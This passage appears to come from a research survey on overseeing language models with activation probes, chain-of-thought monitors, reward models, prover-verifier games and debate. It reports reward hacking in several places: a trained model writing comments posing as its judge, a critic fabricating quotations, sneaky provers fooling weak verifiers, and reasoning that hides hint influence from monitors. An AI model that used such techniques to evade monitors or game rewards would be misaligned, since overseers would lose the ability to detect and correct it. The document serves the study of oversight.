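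But this was inconclusive because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Llama's activations predict whether Llama will succeed, they will usually predict whether Qwen will too. The researchers therefore tested the same trained probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

On these questions, a model's own activations did better by about 5% in all nine combinations of factual dataset and subject model. They still had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that the model is retrieving facts it has learned. Two models may find the same sum difficult for the same reasons, but the obscure facts each has memorised depend partly on chance.

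Selecting only disagreements may exaggerate the advantage, because on these questions anything the other model's activations reveal about its own success is misleading. Selection can't be the whole explanation, since it produced no advantage in mathematics. All the probes were also much less accurate on the disagreements than on the full test sets, so the private signal, though real, would make a poor monitor.

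The researchers repeated the tests with small neural networks in place of the linear probes and found the same pattern. The linear probes had therefore not missed a large private signal in mathematics, at least not one that these networks could find. Limiting a probe to a linear form also did not stop it from using general signs of difficulty to predict Qwen's success, which the researchers discovered only by comparing models.

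### A strong monitor with and without the original run

Another control keeps the same model and changes only which run the monitor reads. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) applied this control in October to monitors with much more capacity than a probe. Each monitor was the subject model with a small set of added trained weights that became active only after the conversation had ended. It could use the model's stored internal states from every layer and token.

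The monitor had to judge why the model had given its answer. In one task, a user asked whether they had behaved badly and hinted at the answer they wanted. In another, the model reviewed a code change that came with a hidden instruction to accept it. The researchers ran each case with and without the hint or instruction, so they knew whether it had changed the answer. The monitor saw only the run with the hint or instruction.

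For the controls, they ran the conversation through the model again in a slightly different form and trained separate monitors on those runs. They paraphrased the text, packed the whole exchange into a single message, or added a note saying that the conversation was a replay. The labels still described the original run.

Across four models, monitors with the original run had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The best controls reached 0.95 to 0.97, and the original run's advantage over the strongest control was at most 0.014, so the monitors mostly didn't need the original run to predict the behaviour. A separate test showed that they could read internal states, because they could tell whether the researchers had added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it, which nothing in the text revealed.

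Activations can still be useful despite this result, because the controls also read activations from the same model. The model may have reached similar internal states when it processed nearly the same text. The original run also helped more when paraphrasing the text changed the model's behaviour. An overseer would most want to look inside the model in those cases, because the wording alone is a poor guide to its behaviour.

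The difference between the scores the model gave its two possible answers in the original run predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. A monitor with access to every layer did only modestly better than this single number.

For a monitor that flags dangerous requests, extra capacity is worthwhile if it catches more on new data at an acceptable cost. It does harm when it fits peculiarities of the training set, as on Qwen3-30B, but ordinary testing exposes this. For a monitor that is meant to detect whether the model is deceiving or yielding to a hint, higher accuracy on new data is not enough, because the monitor may only be better at inferring the answer from the situation. An overseer should count only the monitor's improvement over an equally strong monitor without the subject model's original activations. In the tests on hints and planted instructions, that improvement was about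 0.01 for a monitor with an AUROC of 0.97.

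## Models that read another model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, and people can check the monitor's findings because the text is in ordinary language. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI already uses such monitors on its reasoning models and on agents working inside the company.

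Earlier researchers mostly asked whether written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the answer. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued for the more practical question of whether a monitor can use the text to detect misbehaviour, a property they called monitorability. It depends on the monitor as well as the text, because a capable monitor can infer steps that the text omits and then attribute them to the text.

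### One missing step

Suppose a model has to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. It writes only "I must compute √25 = 5", without explaining where 25 came from, and answers 5. A strong monitor can apply Pythagoras's theorem, so it works out that 3² + 4² = 25 and accepts the solution. A weak monitor can check that √25 is 5 but can't apply the theorem, so it reports a gap.

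The table adds three cases. In the second, the model found the answer in a leaked answer key and squared it to get 25. In the third, the other sides are 3 and 5, so the correct answer is √34. In the fourth, the model states the theorem and shows every step.

| What the model did | Strong monitor's report | Weak monitor's report |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out 3² + 4² without writing it | Reasoning complete | Step missing |
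| Copied 5 from an answer key | Reasoning complete | Step missing |
| Got the sum of squares wrong | Answer wrong | Step missing |
| Wrote out everything | Reasoning complete | Reasoning complete |

In the second case, the strong monitor invents a derivation that the model never performed. When the weak monitor marks the reasoning as complete, the steps must be in the text, because it could not have supplied missing steps itself. But the weak monitor can't distinguish a harmless omission from cheating or a mistake, and only the strong monitor catches the wrong answer.

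### Testing an explanation on a student

Before models wrote long chains of thought, researchers judged explanations by whether they helped an observer predict a model's behaviour. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a small language model, T5-Base, as the observer. It predicted answers to common-sense questions and to questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

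The student's accuracy can be misleading because the question alone may be enough to predict the answer, or the explanation may simply state it. Hase and colleagues corrected for the first problem by subtracting the student's accuracy without the explanation. To detect the second, they showed the student the explanation without the question. If the student could still predict the answer, they counted the explanation as leaking. The final score is

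LAS = ½ (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations),

where each gain is the student's accuracy with the question and explanation minus its accuracy with the question alone.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it from 70% to 50%. The overall gain is 25 points, but the score counts the two groups equally, so it is only ½ (30 − 20) = 5. On the common-sense questions, the student reached 92.3% accuracy with one model's explanations, but those explanations scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. With explanations written by people, the student's accuracy was lower, at 90.1%, but the score was 14.7.

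An explanation's value also depends on what the student already knows. Three of the researchers took the student's role on 600 examples. In 159 of these, the explanation had corrected T5's prediction, but in 104 of those it made no difference to the person. Often the person could already predict the answer from the question.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A student saw a model's answer about one case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted the model's answer about a similar case. Leakage is less of a problem here because an explanation of the first answer does not contain the second. The table shows how much the explanations helped each student. The last column is the gain divided by the student's error rate without explanations.

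| Student | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

The stronger students made better predictions with or without explanations, but gained less from them. Part of the weaker students' larger gain came from correcting a bias. Without explanations, they predicted too often that the model would change its answer.

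Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Across five model families, the replacements removed 28–33% of errors, compared with 30–36% for the original explanations. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could supply, and only about 2 to 4 percentage points depended on the model explaining itself. Explanations could also do harm. For the larger models, all five students made a wrong prediction after 6% to 9% of explanations.

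### Scoring legibility and coverage

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed a less resource-intensive test, in which a language model grades the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains every significant step they would need to reach the answer.

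A strong grader can inflate both scores, because it can understand text that would confuse the user and fill gaps that would stop them. To prevent this, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tell the grader to judge for an unaided user, and to score reasoning in a different language from the question as illegible even if the grader understands it. Their instructions also include the triangle example, in which "I must compute √25 = 5" should get 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage.

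Emmons and colleagues also damaged good reasoning on purpose to check that the scores fell. Encoding or garbling the text lowered legibility to between 0% and 50% of full marks, and removing steps lowered coverage. These checks are less informative about steps that the grader finds obvious, because they removed whole paragraphs or steps that a model had picked out as important. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability implicitly determines which steps a text can skip without losing marks.

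Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the reasoning of five models on difficult questions. The table gives average scores as percentages of full marks.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Legibility, Pro as grader | Legibility, Flash as grader | Coverage, Pro as grader | Coverage, Flash as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
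| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

Flash, the weaker grader, gave DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 scores up to 3.7 points lower than Pro did, as expected if the stronger grader fills in more gaps. But the researchers compared the graders to check whether Pro favoured its own reasoning, and Flash is also a capable model. Both may overlook the same gaps, so their agreement doesn't show that a much weaker reader could follow the text.

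The scores cover only questions that the model answered correctly and were hard enough to require written reasoning. On easier questions, the model may reach its answer first and justify it afterwards. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where monitoring failed even though the model needed the written reasoning to reach its answer. Written reasoning can contain what the model needs to reach an answer and still omit something that influenced that answer.

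### Reasoning that weak models can use

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested a larger model's reasoning on readers that were actually weak, two small models with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. They gave each small model the first part of the reasoning and had it finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer parts and averaged the small models' accuracy. If the larger model skips essential steps, the small ones should get stuck.

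Of the 12 larger models, GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems (81%) but ranked 11th for helping small models. The strong graders in the previous table gave its reasoning nearly full marks. The two studies mostly used different problems, but together they suggest that a strong grader may approve reasoning that a weak reader can't use. Highly accurate models can still help small ones, since Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate and ranked first for helping them.

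Leakage is a concern here too, because part of a solution may already contain the answer. When Roytburg and colleagues counted only the parts before the answer first appeared, the ranking stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84.

They then had the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini act as a monitor and judge whether reasoning was correct. Some errors in the reasoning were real, and another model had inserted the rest. On mathematics, the monitor generally did better with reasoning that had also helped small models finish problems. With DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, its F1 score was 0.90 on inserted errors and 0.85 on real ones. With GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, it scored 0.83 on inserted errors but only 0.47 on real ones.

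Weak monitors can also raise many false alarms. On logic puzzles from law-school entrance exams, the choice of model whose reasoning Phi-3-Mini read mainly affected its false alarms. The share of its flags that were correct varied by 0.80 between those models, while the share of errors it caught varied by only 0.18.

After the researchers controlled for length, how much a model's reasoning helped small models on graduate-level science questions did not predict how well the small models could monitor that reasoning. The researchers suggest that the monitors lacked the scientific knowledge to check it. A weak reader's failure therefore does not prove that the text is incomplete. The reader needs the background knowledge that the intended user would have, or it will report gaps in texts that have none.

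### OpenAI's tests of monitors

Guan and colleagues count a model's reasoning as monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict some property of the model's behaviour. The text must contain the relevant information, and the monitor must be able to interpret it. They argue that the reasoning does not need to include every step. If a model leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication, a monitor that can work out that step can still follow the reasoning.

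OpenAI introduced a set of tests for this in December 2025. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three designs, in all of which the monitor reads the reasoning but not the final answer:

- In an intervention test, researchers run the model with and without an outside influence, such as a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the influence affected the answer.
- In a process test, the monitor has to identify a step in the model's work, such as which theorem it applied.
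- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a property of the final answer.

The usual score combines detections and false alarms:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. The monitor's score is the product of the two. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and 10% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it flags 50% of the others, it scores 0.45, and if it flags everything, it scores 0.

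Intervention tests must account for hinted answers that the model would have given anyway. If a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it, at least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75% of the hinted answers it gives with the hint are due to the hint. A good monitor should flag at least that share.

A strong monitor could do well on a process test by solving the problem itself and naming the theorem it would have used. *The First Few Tokens Matter* reports only sensitivity for these tests, so wrong guesses do not lower the monitor's score. A stricter test would use problems with several valid solutions and check whether the monitor identifies the one the model used.

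Monitors can also appear to miss effects that never happened. OpenAI originally kept every problem on which the hint seemed to have an effect. But random variation makes a hint with no real effect look effective about half of the time, and the monitor is then penalized for not detecting it. In one test that gave models a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, monitoring seemed to get worse late in training. Guan and colleagues found that the models had mostly stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, so there was little left to detect. The researchers now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a hint had an effect and score the monitor on the rest.

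### What a stronger monitor can add

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) divide a monitor's error into two parts. The information gap comes from misreading what the model's reasoning implies about its output. The elicitation error comes from misjudging the output, for example by failing to recognise code that cheats on its tests. More capacity and thinking time can reduce the elicitation error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be the larger part for current models.

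But even a perfect monitor can learn only so much from the text. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the property of interest, such as whether the code cheats. Define the uplift as the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees both X and Z, minus that of an ideal monitor that sees only X. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is how much information the reasoning adds about the property once the prompt is known. If it adds nothing, the uplift is zero, however accurately a strong monitor can guess the property from the prompt.

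*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) shows that changing the monitor may help little when the text lacks the relevant information. The researchers nudged seven models towards certain behaviour, either openly or implicitly, and examined cases where the nudge worked. Five monitors, with different models or instructions, read the same reasoning. Each caught between 4% and 23% of the implicit influences in one setting, and between 14% and 20% in another.

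Even when the researchers counted a case as detected if any of the five monitors flagged it, the rates were only 27% and 21%, compared with 88% and 62% for open nudges. Combining monitors this way also accumulates their false alarms. The low rates suggest the reasoning rarely revealed the implicit influence, though a better monitor might have found traces that all five missed.

Reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor a great deal when the reasoning contains the relevant information. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged that a misleading hint had influenced it. In 55.4% of these cases, the answer shown to the user did not mention the hint, so a monitor that read only the answer would have missed it. But in 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

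Some of the newest models have reasoning that is harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative.

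The decline isn't universal. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) adapted OpenAI's tests for a model that drafts and revises many tokens at once and does more of its computation in vectors that people can't read. They found it about as monitorable as Gemma 4, a similar model that writes one token at a time.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish regular measurements, including how many harmful actions their monitors miss and how much better the monitors do when they can read the model's reasoning than when they see only its actions. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reported only some of the five indicators they recommend. Developers would also need to report the false-alarm rate alongside the share of missed actions, because a monitor could avoid missing any harmful actions by flagging everything.

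Both measurements depend on the monitor's strength. A developer that switches to a stronger monitor may catch more harmful actions even as its models' reasoning becomes less informative. A stronger monitor also infers more from the actions alone, so it can benefit less from access to the reasoning, just as Mayne and colleagues' stronger students gained less from explanations. To measure changes in the reasoning itself, a developer could run the same weaker monitor on each new model, while using the strongest available monitor to catch misbehaviour.

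## Reward models of limited capacity

Developers also use oversight tools to train models. To build a reward model, they usually ask people which of two replies they prefer, then adjust the reward model's scores, r, so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

fits the answers as well as possible.

A reward model invents a finding when its score reflects a pattern of its own instead of people's judgments. For example, people may have preferred longer replies because they contained more information, and the reward model may have learned to reward length. Some newer reward models read the activations of the model they score, and developers may take a high score to mean that the scored model believes its own claim. That finding about the model's state is invented if the score depends on the style of the text.

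### How training differs from reading

A reward model's errors come up more often when its scores are used to select replies or train a model than when they are only used for monitoring. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 wrongly scores higher than any good reply. A monitor that scores ordinary replies will misjudge 0.1% of them. If someone instead samples 1,000 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability that it is wrongly scored is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training increases the error rate further, because each update makes such replies more common. If the score comes from a detector of bad behaviour, training can teach the model to avoid detection without giving up the behaviour.

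Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. In one example, a small model with 12 million parameters chose among answers to a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers it picked "A sponge", and out of 100 it picked one about a tornado. The small model scored the tornado answer higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), while the large model scored it lower (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000 answers the small model picked a pothole, which the large model mistakenly scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

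Random error alone can't explain such a fall. If a score is true quality plus independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of a reply with score s is

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality, so quality still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers may always have been better in that data, but beyond a certain length they stop being better.

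### The argument for low capacity

Few researchers argue for limiting a reward model's capacity to stop it from inventing findings. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) come closest to this argument in *Features as Rewards*. They point out that a reward model with high capacity can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, so it may generalise badly and be easy to exploit. They use probes with very little capacity to reduce the number of possible fits. Other researchers mostly choose small scorers because they need little compute, or as a stand-in for people who oversee a more capable model.

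### Linear scores on activations

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built a reward model that is almost entirely linear. For each token t of an answer, they join the activations from all layers into one vector, hₜ, and compute a score and a weight:

rₜ = w · hₜ + b and gₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u · hₜ + c))).

The reward for the whole answer is the weighted average,

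R = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ.

They trained it on 6,000 questions from each dataset, with eight answers to each question labelled right or wrong. They then used it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 answers to each new question. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct on two mathematics datasets, averaged over three language models and the three numbers of answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | MATH | GSM8K |
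|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 0.2 to 0.3 million | 57.5 | 89.0 |
| Skywork | 7.5 billion | 52.9 | 85.4 |
| Eurus | 7.1 billion | 51.0 | 84.8 |
| Eurus, further trained on the same kind of answers | 7.1 billion | 51.1 | 88.4 |
| UltraRM | 13 billion | 50.1 | 82.9 |

On MATH, a single answer without selection was right about 46% of the time. Question difficulty can't explain the linear score's success, because all the candidates answer the same question. The further-trained Eurus is a useful text-only baseline, and its lower accuracy suggests that the activations made correctness easier to detect. But Eurus may also have needed different training settings.

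This reward model has low capacity only in some respects. On Llama-3.1-8B, w alone has about 135,000 weights, enough to fit any labels on all 48,000 training answers if their average activations are in general position. The reward model also depends on everything an 8-billion-parameter model has computed. Guo and colleagues used the score only to choose among finished answers, so their results don't show whether it would stay accurate if a model were trained to maximize it.

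Prasad and colleagues did train a model against probes. They wanted Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims as supported or false, and the researchers trained attention probes, like those in some monitors, to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes estimated whether a retraction or correction was good, and training rewarded Gemma for

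probe's score × legibility × relevance,

with the original Gemma judging legibility and relevance from the text.

The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but it also used probes to flag claims and to choose the best of 32 corrections. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before correction. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as Gemma wrote, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without the additional training, Gemma with the same monitor and inserted corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31%.

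The probes cost about $3,800 to run for 300 training steps, while Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. When choosing among 256 corrections, the probes outperformed Gemma's written grades of its own corrections by almost 15 percentage points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of low capacity, because only the probes were trained on Gemini's labels.

To make the probes harder to evade, Prasad and colleagues ran them on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training could change its text, but not how the frozen copy processed it. The probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations afterwards, and Gemini's checks showed real improvement, so training had not simply produced text that fooled the probes. The researchers caution that longer training might produce such text. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any consistent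 mistakes could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

Because the copy is frozen, the score describes how the original Gemma represents a piece of text, not what the trained model believes. That is enough if the goal is to reduce false claims, but not if the goal is to determine whether the trained model is honest.

### Narrowing what the reward model can use

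An information bottleneck limits how much a reward model can retain about a reply before scoring it. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced this for reward models trained on human preferences. An encoder turns each reply into a short random code, S, and a second part of the reward model computes the score from S alone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise for each pair of replies:

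log(probability given to the preferred reply) − β × Σ KL(distribution of S given the reply ‖ default distribution of S).

The sum runs over both replies. The penalty is zero if the code has the same distribution for every reply, and grows as the code contains more information about the reply.

Suppose encoding a feature adds 1 to the sum of KL terms for each pair, and β is 0.1. The feature then adds 0.1 to the penalty. If it points to the preferred reply 60% of the time, it can raise the average log-probability by at most 0.02, so the encoder should drop it. If it is right 90% of the time, it can raise the average by up to 0.37, so the encoder should probably keep it.

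The bottleneck should therefore remove features that have little to do with people's choices, but it doesn't protect against a misleading feature that predicts those choices well. If longer replies won 90% of the comparisons, length would pass through the bottleneck even if people never cared about length itself. The encoder can also be a full language model, so the bottleneck limits what reaches the score but not the encoder's computation. *InfoRM* uses the compressed codes to detect when training has started to exploit the reward model.

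*HARVE* (2026) describes a more selective limit for finished reward models. These usually compute the score as a weighted sum of the last activation, w · h. From a small set of good replies and versions altered to exploit the reward model, the method finds several directions that distinguish them. If u₁ to u_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space, the new weights are

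w′ = w − Σ (w · uᵢ)uᵢ.

Moving an activation along any of these directions no longer changes the score. Removing the directions keeps the reward model's full capacity for everything else, but requires developers to know which exploits to remove. If a removed direction also carries information about quality, the score no longer reflects that information.

### Convincing a much smaller verifier

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier in the main experiment had used a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round had two stages:

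1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier versions of the prover.
2. The prover learned to convince this verifier. Its prompt told it to be either helpful, which meant writing correct solutions, or sneaky, which meant writing incorrect ones that looked correct.

The prover's reward depended on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. If v was positive, the reward was v when the solution suited its role and −v when it didn't. Otherwise, the reward was −1. The sneaky solutions gave the verifier new examples of its own mistakes to learn from in the next round, whereas a frozen reward model gets no such correction.

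The researchers tested whether the solutions were easy to check by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. When they trained with the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's final solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

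The prover became easier to check but less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the one trained only on answers.

The verifier's size mattered in both directions.

| Verifier's training compute as a share of the prover's | What happened |
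|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training became unstable and the solutions were weak and repetitive |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The game worked |
| Equal | The prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not get harder to fool |

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier could not check solutions at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. A verifier that can solve the problem itself also needs a clear explanation less, like the strong readers of written reasoning that fill in missing steps. But the researchers did not tune every setting, so the failures with the smallest verifier and with the one the prover's size may have simpler causes.

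Within the working range, smaller verifiers were easier to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack finished verifiers. After its first round of training, a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute withstood every attack within 8,000 steps. Some attacks on a verifier with 1/1,000 of the compute still succeeded after several rounds. Low capacity helped make the explanations readable but did not make the score more robust.

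Kim and Lee removed most of the loss in accuracy by using separate models to solve the problem and explain the solution. They trained the solver only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrote its solution for the verifier while keeping the same answer. With Llama-2-7B as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

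The translator can also invent reasoning. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, as 99.8% of translations did on test problems. This definition does not require the steps to match, so the translator could replace the solver's reasoning with a neater argument of its own. A person could still use that argument to check the answer, but not to learn how the solver found it.

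### Smaller reward models fail sooner

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a reward model has too little capacity and stays fixed during training. They used a 6-billion-parameter model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each.

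They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence between its old and new distributions of replies. The true reward, as judged by the large model, closely followed

R = d(α − βd) when they chose the best of n replies, and

R = d(α − β ln d) when they used reinforcement learning.

α sets the early gain and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up with it. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, while β fell steadily as reward models got larger. Setting the slope of the second curve to zero gives the peak, at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the true reward is βd. The table works this out for made-up values, with α = 1 in both columns.

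| | Smaller reward model, β = 0.5 | Larger reward model, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| True reward at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| True reward at d = 4.5 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| d at which all the gain is gone | 7.4 | 12.2 |

A developer who trained to d = 4.5 would get the largest gain possible with the larger reward model. With the smaller one, the developer would pass the peak and lose part of the gain, while the reward model's own scores would probably still be rising.

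This is strong evidence against shrinking a reward model that reads text, though the test may have favoured large ones. The labels came from another reward model and contained no random errors, so the larger reward models had no human mistakes to memorise. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out labels are equally robust, whatever their size. If so, size helps mainly by making the scores more accurate. A linear score on a large model's activations might then avoid the problem, since it can be accurate with few weights of its own.

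The same pattern appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The second formula also fitted the results of these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Low capacity therefore left them with a cruder explanation of people's choices, the opposite of what one would hope.

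More capacity can't make up for too little data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a general limit in a simplified model, where the quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and nothing is known about the rest. If a share p of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, and K is the permitted KL divergence, the average gain is at most

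σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 7.6, so increasing K beyond 7.6 doesn't raise the limit. This holds for any reward model, because the limit comes from the comparisons. Real reward models can generalise from one reply to similar ones, which the simplified model captures only crudely.

Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M) at all three sizes, and this relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no random errors. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40%.

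Developers can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons as the language model changes. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to d, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that dividing the training into k equal rounds adds βd ln k to the true reward. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work in which retraining slowed exploitation of the reward model but brought smaller gains each time.

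### Weak judges and debate

Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead of training a reward model on comparisons. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when the judge is weaker than the model in training. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics, using the smaller Flash Lite, which stayed frozen, as the judge. They used the known answers only to measure progress.

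The model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, it was writing comments as if it were the judge in about 90% of its solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge further by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, the model learned to exploit it faster.

Debate partly compensated for this weakness. A second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided, and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more important because developers without known answers can't tell when to stop training. Letting the first model reply to the criticism raised accuracy with the weakened judge almost to the level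 reached with the ordinary judge and a single round of criticism.

The critic is also an oversight tool, and against the weakened judge it sometimes made up quotations from solutions and falsely claimed that the other model had misread the problem. In early runs with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues kept the game balanced by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. They acknowledge that this limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error well enough for the judge to understand it.
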